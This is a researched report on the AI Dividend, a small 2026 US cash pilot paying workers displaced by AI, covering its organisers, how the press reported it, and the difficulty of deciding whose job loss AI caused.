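# The AI Dividend: a guaranteed-income pilot for US workers displaced by AI

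## The pilot, its organisers and what has been reported

The AI Dividend is a small cash programme in the United States for people who have lost jobs, pay or job opportunities to artificial intelligence. Payments began in late March 2026. The programme is run by the AI Commons Project, an offshoot of a charity called the Fund for Guaranteed Income, and What We Will, a new organisation for workers in trades that AI is changing. At the launch, they promised 25 to 50 people $1,000 a month for a year, without conditions.

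That is very few people compared with the close to 400,000 tech workers who had lost their jobs since 2025, a figure Bansal (2026) reported in June in *Tech Workers Are Fighting Against Silicon Valley's AI Push*. Employers attributed only some of those job losses to AI. The programme is a small trial of something its organisers would like to see done on a large scale. They told Business Insider that they wanted to test what a safety net for widespread AI disruption could look like (*Tech Organizers Are Piloting a Basic Income Program for AI Job Losses*, 2026).

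### What kind of payment it is

The AI Dividend is better described as a guaranteed income than as a "basic income", the term most headlines used. A guaranteed income gives a chosen group of people regular cash to spend as they like, usually for a limited time. The group might be poor families in one city, young people leaving foster care or, in this case, workers who have lost their livelihoods to AI.

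Universal basic income (UBI) goes to every individual, without a means test (a check on income or savings) or any duty to work. Mureithi (2026) describes it as a regular payment to everyone, whatever their job or wealth, in *AI Is Reshaping Work. Economic Security Must Evolve Too*, written for the Basic Income Earth Network (BIEN), an international association that studies and promotes the idea. When the AI Dividend launched, BIEN (2026) reposted the opening of the first news report under a heading which warned that "basic income", as the article used it, did not meet BIEN's definition. The AI Dividend is not universal because it goes to at most 50 people, chosen for how they lost their work.

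Nicholas Salazar, who heads the Fund for Guaranteed Income, told Business Insider that universal basic income (UBI) is universal, unconditional and supposed to be permanent. He said his programme, by contrast, is for workers displaced by AI, "which means it's conditional", and lasts between six and 12 months.

Salazar used "conditional" to describe the entry rule, which need not conflict with the "no strings" description at the launch. In this field, "unconditional" normally means that once the organisers have selected someone, the payment does not depend on what that person does or buys. A programme can be unconditional in that sense and still have very strict rules about who can join.

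### The Fund for Guaranteed Income

The experience with cash comes from the Fund, a public charity founded by Nika Soon-Shiong. It started in August 2020, according to its entry on the giving site Propeller. Two months later, the mayor of Compton, a city in Los Angeles County, announced the Fund's first programme, the Compton Pledge, which would give about 800 low-income residents recurring cash over two years. The press release, Jain Family Institute's *JFI, Mayor Aja Brown, and Fund for Guaranteed Income announce largest city-based* (2020), described it as the largest city-led pilot in the US. The programme was also meant for people whom public benefits often miss, such as informal workers, immigrants of varied legal status and people who had been in prison.

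Soon-Shiong (2023) wrote that by March 2023 the Compton Pledge had paid out $6 million and the Fund was connecting about 2,000 low-income residents a month to cash and other help. In Long Beach, the Fund built the payment platform for a city programme that was to give 250 single-parent families $500 a month for a year. The Appeal's biography *Nika Soon-Shiong* credits the Fund with work on cash programmes in 12 American cities, including one programme for incarcerated people.

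So the Fund had more than five years' experience of getting money to people every month when it began the AI Dividend. A pilot with fifty recipients is small by its standards. The Fund is a mid-sized charity that took in $5.4 million in 2024 and spent $4.9 million, according to the tax filing reproduced by Siviq, a site that collects charity accounts. AI Coachella Valley's *First AI-Specific Cash Assistance Program Launches as UBI Debate Accelerates* (2026) says the Fund distributed over $25 million before the AI Dividend began. At the 2024 rate, the Fund's total spending, including salaries, would take about five years to reach that sum. The $25 million may well include money from cities and other partners that the Fund distributed for them, but nothing in the brief explains the figure.

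Cause IQ, which also draws on tax filings, lists Salazar as chief operating officer at a time when Soon-Shiong was still executive director. By the spring of 2026 he was executive director and was speaking for the new programme.

Much less is on record about the AI Commons Project. Gizmodo's *A Program Is Now Sending Basic Income Payments to AI-Impacted Workers* calls it a subsidiary of the Fund. According to Moneywise's *A basic income program trial is sending $1,000 each month to people*, people apply for the AI Dividend through a survey on the project's website. Business Insider names the Fund as co-leader and mentions "the AI Commons" only in a photo caption. Whatever its legal form, the project appears to be the Fund's arm for this work rather than a separate backer.

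### What We Will and Kaitlin Cort

What We Will is a worker centre, younger than the Fund and with a different role. Worker centres grew up in the United States among day labourers, domestic workers and street vendors. They give practical help to people without a union and try to organise them. According to its own page, What We Will began within the Tech Workers Coalition and grew out of the mass layoffs of 2025 and 2026. The Tech Workers Coalition's *Worker power in the tech industry* describes the coalition as an all-volunteer body of workers in and around the industry. What We Will takes its name from a slogan of the 1860s campaign for the eight-hour day, which called for eight hours of work, eight of rest and eight "for what we will".

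The group offers, or plans to offer, help with claiming benefits, negotiating severance and finding legal and immigration advice. Its organisers track WARN notices, which US law requires larger employers to give before mass layoffs, so that they can reach workers before their jobs end. They also campaign for longer notice periods, broader unemployment insurance and a 32-hour week. The same page describes the programmes as "in development" and appeals for volunteers and funding, so it is unclear how much of this work has begun. The group was organising publicly before the first payments. On 22 February 2026 it held a mass call with laid-off workers from Amazon and the Washington Post's tech union, which it advertised in *Join Our Mass Call* (What We Will, 2026).

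Its founder, Kaitlin Cort, is a software engineer and programming teacher who started out as a labour organiser. She co-founded Red Canary Song, a worker centre for Chinese and Korean massage workers, and later built software for basic income pilots at a company called AidKit. These details come from a grant application that she and several of the same colleagues made in January 2026 under another name, Union of the Future Unemployed.

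The application is the best evidence of how quickly the cash programme came together. Its budget for the first year was $250,000, nearly all of it for staff and technology. The only cash for workers in the 18-month plan was a mutual aid fund of $10,000, to open in the second half of the first year. The application listed "AI Transition Basic Income pilots" among ideas one to four years off, but two months later Cort was helping to run one. The partnership with the Fund presumably made this possible, although neither side seems to have explained how they met.

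Cort told Brian Merchant, the technology journalist who first reported the launch, that she wanted such a programme because she had spent several years mentoring students who struggled to find any job at all. She said openings for beginners dried up as managers adopted coding assistants such as Copilot and Claude. In remarks that Moneywise reprinted, she said the few students who did find work had often ended up in "demeaning" jobs, where they checked repetitive tasks and validated AI-written code but did little real engineering.

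Many of Cort's students had come to programming from other careers, through short, intensive bootcamps. Jennifer Tovar, for example, taught at a primary school in Texas before she retrained in one of Cort's classes. The investment company Vanguard later laid her off, and she joined Cort's team. Charities and governments had for years recommended retraining as a programmer to people in declining trades, and the grant application gives the failure of that route as the reason for acting now.

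The wider evidence supports Cort quite well on the shortage of entry-level jobs. Business Insider cites the data company SignalFire, which found that the largest tech firms hired less than half as many new graduates in 2024 as in 2019. The cause is harder to establish. The comparison starts three years before ChatGPT came out, so some of the fall may have little to do with AI. Cort's team conceded in January that employers were also correcting for over-hiring in the pandemic, and that the full picture would take years to emerge. They argued that waiting for proof would leave people without help when they most needed it.

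### The reports from March to December 2026

Merchant broke the news in his newsletter, *Blood in the Machine*, in the week the first payments went out. A local brief from AI Coachella Valley dates those payments to 25 March. Merchant wrote only "this week" and Business Insider "late March", so the month is well supported, but the exact day comes from one source.

Merchant's article is also the source for most of the other coverage. Gizmodo, Moneywise and Gadget Review's *Laid Off by AI?* all credit him, and none seems to have added much reporting of its own. The five or six articles that give "25 to 50 workers" therefore amount to one source, Merchant, who relied on what the organisers told him. The same is true of the reports that the organisers have $300,000 in hand and plan to pay out $3 million during 2026.

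Fast Company wrote about the programme in April, and Business Insider followed in May with new interviews. By then there were nearly 50 participants, so the organisers had almost filled the places they announced. The stipend had become "up to" $1,000, and the term was now six to 12 months. Business Insider also wrote that the programme "will distribute" $3 million over a year, which is firmer than anything the organisers had promised in March. It called the Fund a labour rights organisation, which better describes What We Will.

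The May article is most useful for naming a recipient, Dean Grey, whose account shows that the money is reaching somebody. Grey drove trucks before he went into tech. He had been through several bootcamps and one short contract, and had then sent hundreds of applications without success. He called the monthly cheques "amazing" and said the programme was so new that its curriculum was unfinished. The organisers probably put him in touch with the reporter, so his account doesn't show how the typical participant is doing.

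The same article describes the AI Dividend as "already working with hundreds of laid-off workers", about 270 of them from the software company Oracle. When the article ran as *A tech worker coalition is piloting a basic income program* (2026), the summary at the top included the Oracle figure. The 270 workers cannot all have been recipients, since the pilot had fewer than 50 participants. Paying 270 people $1,000 each would have used nine tenths of the initial $300,000 in a single month.

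The organisers are known to have helped the Oracle workers in a dispute over severance. Oracle told the workers on 31 March, days after the first AI Dividend payments, that it was ending their jobs. Through Cort they set up a Slack channel that grew to hundreds of members, Bansal found, and they drafted a set of demands together. In the *Letter from Current and Former Oracle Employees of Oracle*, which What We Will and the Tech Workers Coalition coordinated, they asked for at least 16 weeks' pay, six months of health cover, and either career counselling or $5,000 each for retraining. Oracle replied that it would accept only individual letters. The workers sent those as well, without result. Some of them may have applied for the AI Dividend, and a few may be receiving it, but no report gives a number.

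As of early December 2026, there appear to be no reports on the AI Dividend itself since May, and no published results. Bansal interviewed Cort in June about union organising, but the article does not mention the cash programme. In October, the radio programme Marketplace covered cash payments and AI job losses in *Could UBI help in a time of job disruptions from AI?* (2026), but its examples were pilots in the San Francisco Bay Area that had paid about $1,300 a month. The lack of results is unsurprising for anyone who started a 12-month term in March, because their payments would still be running. Anyone on a six-month term would have received their last payment around September, and how they have fared since is unknown outside the programme.

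### Whether it was the first

Merchant introduced the AI Dividend as the first basic income programme for workers who had lost pay, jobs or opportunities to AI. AI Coachella Valley describes it more narrowly, as the first in the United States to explicitly target workers displaced by AI.

Most of the pilot's features had been tried before. Fear that technology would destroy jobs had inspired a much bigger cash experiment, which Sam Altman of OpenAI offered to fund in 2016. At the time, Altman expected that some kind of national payment would become necessary as machines took over work, according to OPB's *As new tech threatens jobs, Silicon Valley promotes no-strings cash aid* (2024). But the experiment recruited people on low and moderate incomes, and participants did not have to show that they had lost a job to a machine.

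Selecting people by the kind of work they do was not new either. In January 2024, a pilot in Ann Arbor, Michigan, began paying $528 a month to 100 entrepreneurs, gig workers and other independent workers with low incomes, according to Poverty Solutions' *Payments begin for 100 low-income entrepreneurs* (2024). The federal government had also for decades offered special help for one cause of job loss through Trade Adjustment Assistance, which supported workers certified as having lost their jobs to foreign trade.

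The claim that the pilot is the first of its kind is probably right in a narrow sense, since no earlier programme is known to have given unrestricted monthly cash to people on the basis of harm from AI. However, nobody seems to have searched thoroughly for one. The claim started with Merchant's report, and later articles mostly copied it.

### Other plans with the same name

The phrase "AI dividend" predates the pilot and is not exclusive to it. In June 2025, the think tank Capita used it in *The New Commons* for a proposal to share part of the wealth that AI generates. During 2026, the phrase became a campaign slogan.

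Alex Bores, a Democratic candidate for Congress in New York, announced an "AI dividend" in April, a few weeks after the pilot began. It would be a federal programme of direct payments that starts only if AI displaces American workers on a serious scale. The money would come from a tax on the use of AI, public shareholdings in the leading AI companies and changes to the tax code, according to Axios' *Alex Bores rolls out "AI dividend" plan to share AI wealth* (2026). James Talarico, running for the Senate in Texas, used the term for a plan under which every citizen would own a piece of the AI companies and receive what he called "royalty checks", according to Knight's *Texas Senate Nominee James Talarico Puts an "AI Dividend" at the Center* (2026). A petition called The AI Pledge for Humanity uses it for a permanent income floor for everybody, which would actually be a UBI.

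Readers are most likely to confuse the pilot with a bill that Senator Bernie Sanders introduced in June. The bill would put half the ownership of the top AI companies into a public fund worth roughly $7 trillion and pay taxpayers $1,000 a year from it, according to Wright (2026), in *Bernie Sanders' New AI Bill Would Pay Americans $1,000 a Year*. The pilot's announced payments are $1,000 a month.

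A dividend is ordinarily an owner's share of a company's profits. The plans of Talarico and Sanders fit that meaning, but the pilot does not, because its recipients own no part of any AI company. The organisers pay them out of whatever money they can raise, and they hope the big AI companies will donate some of it.

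## Deciding whose job loss was caused by AI

A programme for people harmed by AI needs a way to decide whether AI, and not some other cause, led to a particular loss of work. This is usually called attribution. The organisers of the AI Dividend have said a fair amount about whom they want to help, but very little about how they check whether someone qualifies.

### How the pilot picks its recipients

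People apply through an online survey, and the organisers contact those who qualify, according to Moneywise. Merchant reported that the AI Commons Project team assesses each applicant and admits people on a rolling basis. Rolling admission will complicate any later comparison with people who were not paid. A newsletter item, *Here's the Latest and Biggest UBI-Related News*, pointed workers to the survey even if they only wanted to learn more or to tell the organisers about AI in their workplaces, so any published count of completed surveys will overstate the number of applicants.

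The launch wording that BIEN reposted, "lost pay, jobs, or opportunities to AI", is broad and could cover a dismissed call-centre worker, a copywriter who still has clients but at half the old rate, and a graduate who has never had a job. Without recent earnings, the graduate would not normally qualify for unemployment insurance (UI), the state-run benefit for people who lose a job through no fault of their own.

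Cort told Merchant that the programme was not only for tech workers. She named call-centre workers, copywriters, journalists, creative workers and data annotators, who label the examples AI systems learn from. But many of the first recipients came from tech. Some had low incomes, some were aspiring software engineers who had never found work, and some had lost tech jobs and had been looking for more than a year. Cort said this was because AI had hit software engineering especially hard and many of her own students had pressing needs.

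By May the description had narrowed. *A tech worker coalition is piloting a basic income program* mentions entry-level workers who cannot find a job and tech workers who lost theirs because of AI, but not call centres or copywriters. The change may only reflect the reporter's emphasis, since the organisers have not published a breakdown of recipients by occupation.

The organisers' contacts from Cort's classes and the Tech Workers Coalition probably influenced who was in the first intake. A laid-off call-centre agent with no friends in the industry was less likely to hear about the survey in March. This matters little if the aim is to get money to people who need it, but it is a reason not to treat the recipients as representative of workers harmed by AI.

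The organisers do not appear to have published any of the following:

- what evidence an applicant must show, if any, that AI was the cause
- whether there is an income limit, or a minimum time out of work
- how large a fall in pay counts as "lost pay"
- how many people applied, and how many of them qualified
- how the team chooses when more people qualify than it can pay

The pilot has at most 50 places, so the rule for choosing among eligible people may well matter more than the eligibility rule. Salazar told Business Insider that some participants were facing homelessness, which suggests that need affects selection, though it could also just reflect who applied.

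### Why the cause is hard to establish

AI displacement means losing a job, pay or openings because AI does the work or because an employer expects it to. Applying that definition to one person means deciding whether she would have the job today if AI had never arrived, which nobody can observe.

The easiest case appears to be a company that replaces phone staff with a chatbot. Suppose the chatbot takes over a third of the work of a team of thirty, and the manager dismisses ten people. AI explains the number of dismissals, but not why these ten were chosen. The manager may have picked the newest, the most expensive or the least liked, so each of the ten could truthfully give two reasons for being out of work.

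In other cases, no AI system does the lost work. Challenger, Gray & Christmas is a firm that helps dismissed workers find new jobs and publishes a monthly count of announced layoffs. Its chief revenue officer, Andy Challenger, said of the tech cuts in April 2026 that, whether or not AI was replacing individual jobs, it was replacing the money for them, according to Newswav's *Companies blame AI for deep job cuts*. A programmer who loses her job so that her employer can afford more computing power has lost it to AI in some sense, even if the software can't do her work. The definition above would exclude her, but the pilot's phrase "lost to AI" could include her, and the organisers haven't said which they intend.

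Some employers blame AI for layoffs they made for other reasons. Gizmodo describes this "AI washing" as cutting staff to save money and then adding an AI explanation to please shareholders. Companies can also have reasons to deny a link. Epic Games stressed that its layoffs of more than 1,000 people were not a move to replace them with AI. Outsiders have no good way to check either kind of statement.

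It is even harder to tell whether AI is the reason an employer never opened a job, and these unopened jobs may be the largest group. In November 2026, the Burning Glass Institute, which studies the labour market, and RAISE US, a group co-founded by former Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo, published an estimate of how many white-collar jobs are missing from the US economy. They extended the 2005 to 2019 growth path to the present and got about 33.4 million white-collar jobs, 1.5 million more than the actual figure of about 31.9 million (Irwin and Brown, 2026, *1m+ missing jobs*).

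The researchers concluded that companies had never hired the missing workers, rather than hiring them and later laying them off. The employment figures partly support this. White-collar employment has fallen by about 700,000 since April 2023. The other roughly 800,000 missing jobs are ones the old trend would have added since then, so nobody can have been laid off from them. The fall of 700,000 could also have happened without layoffs, because employment falls when companies don't replace people who leave.

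This gap is weak evidence that AI is the cause. The estimate assumes that white-collar work would have kept growing as it did before the pandemic, and the researchers name higher interest rates and the unwinding of pandemic hiring as possible causes. Their evidence on entry-level jobs points more directly to AI, though the effect is modest. In industries that use AI widely, the entry-level share of job postings in the year to June 2026 was 3% to 8% below its 2021–2026 average, while across the broader economy it hardly changed.

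Economists at the Canadian bank RBC are more doubtful, and in *Frozen job ladder* they call it too early to declare a break caused by AI. If software were replacing workers, output per worker should be rising fast, as it did when computers and the internet spread and productivity growth passed 3% a year, but the latest annual rate they had was 0.8%. Still, they find the sharpest departures from earlier employment trends in finance, insurance and information services, where optimism about AI is also highest. Weak productivity growth doesn't rule out that AI, or hopes for it, has already led some employers in those industries to stop hiring.

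AI may keep someone from finding another job even if it had nothing to do with their dismissal, which further complicates a programme like the AI Dividend. Someone whose employer cut back in 2024 because of interest rates might have found similar work within months in an earlier decade. The reverse also happens. Cort told Business Insider that many of the workers her group was helping, including people from Oracle, had experience that didn't match current demand. She gave the example of someone who had spent many years on one old part of a Java code base. Programmers with dated skills had trouble finding work long before 2022.

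### The worker's own account

The simplest test is to ask applicants whether AI caused their job loss. The pilot probably relies heavily on their answers, since applicants begin with a survey and no report mentions them submitting any documents.

Workers can report things that no official record contains. A freelance illustrator has no employer to announce a layoff, but she can report that a client wrote to say he would use an image generator from now on. A copywriter can say that her work is now correcting machine drafts for less money. Would-be engineers who have sent out hundreds of applications can at least describe their search.

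But workers often don't know why they lost a job, and they are even less likely to know why they failed to get one. In the summer of 2026 the sociologist Jeffrey Dixon had the polling company YouGov ask 1,250 American workers whether they had lost a job due to AI since 2023. *AI and the Jobs Never Posted* (SmarterArticles, 2026) reports that about 3%, or around 38 people, said yes and between 3% and 4% were not sure. The question covered only lost jobs, so a graduate who had never found work would have had to answer no.

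People's beliefs about AI and their jobs do, however, vary with how exposed their work is and how they use AI. Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, analysed interview and survey answers and found that workers in the most exposed quarter of occupations mentioned a threat to their jobs three times as often as those in the least exposed quarter. Hartley, Jolevski and colleagues found that fear of losing a job rises with hours of AI use, and is concentrated among people who use AI for the core of their work, such as programming, rather than for drafting text. But they found no statistically significant change in job postings or layoffs in the more exposed occupations. They suggest that workers learn what the tools can replace by using them, and form beliefs about displacement well before any job loss happens.

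If that is right, a programmer's testimony is decent evidence that AI can do much of her job, but weaker evidence of why her manager dismissed her. Applicants could also receive up to $12,000 if AI was the cause, which gives even honest people who are unsure a reason to conclude that it was. Organisers could reduce the problem by asking for whatever evidence exists, such as a message from a client, invoices from before and after, or the company's announcement to staff, though applicants who were never hired will have none of these.

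### What employers announce and report

News reports most often cite figures from Challenger, Gray & Christmas, a firm that counts announced job cuts and sorts them by the reason the employer gave. It has tracked AI as a reason since 2023. Human Resources Director's *AI job cuts near 21,000, the highest monthly total since May* (2026) reports that employers named AI for 20,992 cuts in November 2026, 28% of that month's total. That brought the total since 2023 to 214,218. Two thirds of those cuts, 142,393, were announced in the first eleven months of 2026, when AI accounted for about a fifth of all announced cuts.

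The monthly numbers jump about a great deal:

| Month in 2026 | Announced cuts for which employers named AI |
|---|---|
| January | 7,624 |
| April | 21,490 |
| May | 38,579 |
| June | 14,029 |
| October | 1,265 |
| November | 20,992 |

The swings in the series, including the thirtyfold fall between May and October, reflect when a few large employers make announcements and how they word them, not equally large changes in AI's ability to do office work. The November increase came largely from consumer goods companies and insurers. Procter & Gamble, for instance, gave AI as one reason for a plan to cut 20% to 30% of its product-supply jobs by 2030. Some of the workers counted in the November 2026 figure may therefore keep their jobs for years, and nobody yet knows who they are. CME Group (2026), which runs financial exchanges, advises caution with the series partly because it does not separate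 layoffs planned for the near term from others.

The count also rests on employers' own explanations, which nobody verifies. Total announced cuts fell by 41%, from 1,170,821 in the first eleven months of 2025 to 692,510 in the same months of 2026, according to Blumenfeld (2026), in *Challenger Report*. Over the same period, the cuts blamed on AI rose by 160%. These figures are consistent with AI displacing more people in an otherwise calmer year, but also with employers using AI as a more flattering explanation for cuts they would have made anyway.

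Challenger, Gray & Christmas itself said in its *Challenger Report* for January 2026 that the size of AI's effect on layoffs was difficult to determine. Elena Magrini, an economist at the labour data company Lightcast, said in Human Resources Director's *AI blamed for 112,713 job cuts* (2026) that the data did not show AI replacing workers in large numbers.

Employers are not very good at predicting AI's effect on their own staff, either. About a year before its 2026 survey, McKinsey found that 32% of respondents expected AI to shrink their workforce within twelve months. In the 2026 survey, 14% said it had, and two thirds reported little or no change, according to *AI Is Changing Who Gets Hired Before It Changes How People Work* (Rike and Buchanan, 2026). This gap matters for attribution because a company can dismiss people it expects AI to replace, then discover that the software can't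 do their work. Those people lost their jobs to AI under the definition used here, even though an inspection of the workplace a year later would find no AI doing it.

In March 2025, New York State's labour department began asking employers on its WARN notice form whether technological innovation or automation was a reason for the job cuts and, if so, what kind of technology was involved, such as AI or robots. Reporters who looked at the filings from roughly the first year found no employer that had ticked the box, although Amazon and Goldman Sachs were among the companies that had filed notices.

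During overlapping periods, US employers blamed AI for tens of thousands of job cuts in public announcements but for practically none on a New York government form. Incentives probably explain much of the difference. Executives who credit AI in front of investors sound modern, but they gain nothing by ticking a box on a state form and may invite a lawsuit, a union campaign or a new tax. The two sets of companies also differ, and a lawyer may read "automation" on the form as narrower than "AI" in a press release.

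In November 2025 Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Mark Warner, a Democrat, introduced the AI-Related Job Impacts Clarity Act, which would make such reporting compulsory. Every quarter, large companies and federal agencies would have to tell the Department of Labor how many people they had laid off, hired or retrained because of AI, and how many positions they had decided not to fill because of it. The bill does not appear to have become law. If it did, the figures on unfilled positions would be the first official count of the jobs that never opened, but they would still depend on employers' honesty and would not identify the people who might have got those jobs.

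A specific statement from an employer is strong evidence that AI caused an applicant's job loss. If an employer writes to a support agent that an automated system will take over her queue on 1 June, the letter should settle the matter for most purposes. But this test leaves out many people. Small companies make no announcements and fall below the size at which WARN applies. Freelancers have clients instead of employers. Dean Grey, the recipient whom Business Insider interviewed, had a short contract, and no company is likely to have filed a notice when it ended.

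### Occupational exposure scores

Economists who study AI and jobs mostly avoid the question of what caused a particular worker's job loss. They score each occupation's exposure to AI, then compare more and less exposed groups. For the early scores, experts judged which tasks AI could do, using the task lists in O*NET, a government-sponsored database of occupations. Newer scores use records of what people do with AI systems. *The Impact of AI on the U.S. Labor Market* (Edlich and Slok, 2026) uses scores based on logs of conversations with Claude and classes an occupation as highly exposed if it scored at least 0.5.

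An organiser could look up the score for an applicant's last job, or the job she trained for, and admit her if it was high enough. This would be cheap, consistent and hard for applicants to manipulate. It would also work for people who were never hired, whom employer statements don't cover.

The evidence that exposure to AI is associated with harm to workers is mixed. Edlich and Slok, of the investment company Apollo, compared 321 occupations between 2015 and 2025. They found no detectable effect on employment in highly exposed occupations, but a 6.7% decline in real wage growth after 2023, and a 10.7% decline for the lowest-paid quarter. Hartley and colleagues found no significant effect on postings or layoffs either.

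Studies of people starting their careers find worse effects. Moneywise cites the Stanford economists Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen, who found a 13% drop in employment since 2022 among early-career workers in the fields most exposed to AI. *Graduating into Disruption* (2026), a US Census Bureau working paper, compares college majors. New graduates from the most exposed majors had initial employment 5 percentage points lower and earnings 13% lower, partly because they moved into lower-paying sectors.

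These findings can be compatible. If companies keep their experienced staff and stop recruiting beginners, the average for an occupation will hardly change for several years, even while the youngest applicants do badly. If this is happening, a high exposure score is better evidence of displacement by AI for a recent computer science graduate than for a 45-year-old in the same field, and a sensible screen would consider career stage as well as occupation.

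Even then, a score describes a group. Taken at face value, the Census Bureau result means that about five more graduates than expected in every hundred from the most exposed majors are without work at first. Other graduates from those majors would have been out of work anyway, and an organiser can't use the score to tell the two groups apart. The test also admits people from exposed occupations who lost their jobs for unrelated reasons, such as a programmer whose start-up ran out of money, and excludes people in low-scoring occupations whose employers cut their jobs to pay for AI. The cut-off is somewhat arbitrary too, because an occupation scoring 0.49 is in practice no different from one scoring 0.51.

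Lost pay is the hardest harm to attribute to AI. If AI has slightly slowed wage growth for the 5.8 million workers whom Edlich and Slok count as affected, hardly any of them could prove that they earn less because of it.

### Certifying a whole workplace

Under Trade Adjustment Assistance (TAA), the US government spent decades deciding whether foreign trade had cost people their jobs. Officials made this decision for a group of workers at one company, or one part of it, rather than for each worker. If they certified the group, every member could then apply for help without proving the cause again.

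Three workers together, a union, the employer or a state agency could file a petition. Investigators at the Department of Labor then checked whether a significant share of the group had lost their jobs or were at risk of losing them. In the standard import case, they also had to find that the company's sales or production had fallen, that imports of competing goods had risen, and that this increase had "contributed importantly" to the job losses. The law defined this as a cause that is important but not necessarily more important than any other. A second route covered companies that moved production abroad.

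That definition would be useful for AI because the investigator would only have to decide whether AI was one of the important reasons for a layoff. Whether AI or interest rates mattered more is probably unanswerable for most layoffs. Because the inquiry covers a whole workplace, the investigator can also use evidence that no single worker could obtain, such as budgets, software contracts and staffing plans. The Department could subpoena records when companies would not cooperate, which a charity cannot do.

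TAA's investigators could use customs records to track imports, and the Department could ask a company's customers whether they had switched to foreign suppliers. No agency keeps a comparable record of work passing from employees to software, so an investigator looking into AI would depend largely on the employer's documents. The New York experience suggests that employers would not be very forthcoming.

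For years the Department turned down many petitions from software workers whose jobs had gone overseas, saying the workers did not produce an "article" as the law required. It changed its policy in 2006, after several groups sued. Any legal definition of AI displacement would cause similar disputes, such as whether a spreadsheet macro or a scheduling program in use since 2015 counts as AI.

Certification was also slow. The law gave the Department 40 days to decide on a petition, but decisions took far longer after Congress widened the programme in 2009 and the number of petitions rose sharply. A certificate could cover people who had lost their jobs up to a year before the petition, so a late decision did not necessarily make them ineligible, but it left them without help during the months when savings run out.

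Congress then let the programme lapse. From 1 July 2022 the Department could not certify new groups, and it stopped work on pending petitions. People who had already qualified could still receive help, but trade-displaced workers whose colleagues filed a few months too late got none, however strong their case.

For the AI Dividend, certification would suit perhaps one group, the 270 or so laid-off Oracle workers. TAA was built for groups like this, with one employer, one layoff date and one set of documents. A single investigation into whether AI, or spending on it, contributed importantly to Oracle's cuts could have settled the matter for all of them. Certification could not help Grey, or an aspiring engineer who never had a workplace to certify.

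### What an imperfect test lets in

It is easy to overestimate how much even a fairly good test achieves. The numbers in the following example are invented.

Suppose 100 people apply, and 20 of them lost their jobs because of AI. The organisers use a test that accepts 90% of those 20. It also accepts 40% of the other 80, because people who lost work for other reasons often have similar stories and occupations and sincerely believe AI was to blame. The test therefore accepts 18 people who lost their jobs because of AI and 32 who didn't, so only 36% of the 50 people accepted are true cases.

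In general, if *b* is the share of true cases among applicants, *s* the share of true cases that the test accepts and *f* the share of other applicants that it accepts, then

share of true cases among those accepted = *sb* / (*sb* + *f*(1 − *b*)).

With the numbers above, this is 0.18 / (0.18 + 0.32) = 0.36. The result depends heavily on *b*, which the organisers cannot know. If AI had caused half of the applicants' job losses, 69% of those who passed the same test would be true cases. Employers blamed AI for about a fifth of announced job cuts in 2026, close to the 20% in the example, but the true share among applicants could be much higher because they chose to apply to a programme called the AI Dividend.

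A stricter test admits fewer ineligible applicants but also rejects more eligible ones. Suppose the organisers require a written statement from the employer, and this rule accepts half of the true cases and only 5% of the others. Out of the same 100 applicants, they would now admit ten true cases and four others. True cases would make up 71% of the group, but ten people who did lose work to AI would have been turned away, most of them probably freelancers, contractors and people who were never hired, and 36 of the 50 places would still be empty.

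### Why a small pilot might accept a loose test

A charity with $300,000 has a strong case for being lenient. Wrongly admitting someone who is out of work or short of income for a different reason does less harm than wrongly refusing someone who may then lose their home. Salazar's remark about participants facing homelessness suggests that this is a real possibility for some of them.

Investigating applications also costs money that could go to recipients. If a staff member spent two days on each of several hundred applications, the wages could easily use up a large part of the initial fund. Workers would also have to wait, as TAA petitioners did. Cort's team objected to holding out for proof for this reason in January. The think tank Equitable Growth makes a similar argument about public policy in *Five policy planks to prepare U.S. workers for dislocation*, saying that uncertainty about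 the pace and size of AI job losses is no excuse for failing to help workers now.

A loose test can even be more accurate for some purposes. The Burning Glass and RAISE US researchers suspect that most of the damage is jobs that never open. If they are right, any rule that requires a dismissal and documentation will favor the less common kind of harm. The pilot also accepts people who never got a first job, which is unusual but sensible on this evidence.

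Counting people whose job loss wasn't caused by AI as AI-displaced can distort the pilot's results. Suppose that after a year, 30% of the 18 AI-displaced people in the hypothetical group of 50 have found work, against 60% of the other 32. About 25 of the 50 would then have jobs. A report that half of AI-displaced workers were back at work within a year would be badly wrong, since the true figure would be 30%. The error could also run the other way. If the other 32 had done worse than the AI cases, for reasons such as health or location, readers would conclude that AI displacement was harder to recover from than it is.

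Establishing why recipients lost work matters more for the AI Dividend than for most cash pilots because its purpose is to learn about a safety net specifically for AI disruption. A city that gives money to poor families can check that they are poor. If the organisers of this pilot can't say how many recipients lost work to AI, the outcomes would still be worth knowing, but they would describe struggling workers, many of them from tech, who believed that AI had harmed them.

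Such a loose standard would be much harder to defend in a large public program. *Resilient by Design* proposes an "AI Adjustment Insurance" that would give displaced workers longer unemployment benefits, retraining and insurance against lower wages. Officials would have to decide who counted as displaced by AI, with far more money at stake and far more people who had a reason to say AI caused their job loss. The paper also proposes a small cash benefit for everyone, which would not require that decision.

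The AI Dividend's organisers could reduce the drawbacks of a loose test without turning anybody away by recording the grounds for each admission separately from the decision to admit. They might note that one recipient's employer had announced an AI system in writing, that another's freelance income fell by half after two clients switched to a chatbot, and that a third had applied for 300 junior programming jobs without an offer. With at most 50 recipients, each of these groups would be too small to support firm conclusions, but readers could see what kinds of job loss the results covered. The organisers may already keep such records, since they have said they are collecting data on how the money helps.

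## Setting the amount, the length and the conditions

The organisers have to decide how much to pay recipients, for how long, and what would end the payments early. Their published answers changed between March and May, and some of the rules that matter most to recipients are still not public.

### The terms in March and in May

According to the launch report that BIEN reposted, the pilot would pay $1,000 a month for a year. Merchant said the stipend would run through 2026 and into 2027, which is consistent with 12 months of payments for anyone who joined in the spring.

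The shorter term of six to 12 months is the better supported of the two changes reported in May, because it comes from a direct quotation of Salazar. The other change, a stipend of "up to" $1,000, is in the reporter's words, and a summary line at the top of *A tech worker coalition is piloting a basic income program* gives a flat $1,000. Some participants may get less, or the phrase may just be imprecise.

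A recipient would get $12,000 over a year at the full rate, but at most $6,000 over six months. No report explains who gets which version. Limited funding is one plausible reason for the change, since the initial $300,000 would not pay 50 people for a full year at the full rate.

Salazar used "conditional" only to describe who can enter the pilot. "No strings" ought to mean that continued payment has no conditions, such as attending classes or staying out of work, but the organisers have not said publicly whether participants who find a job or skip the training will still be paid.

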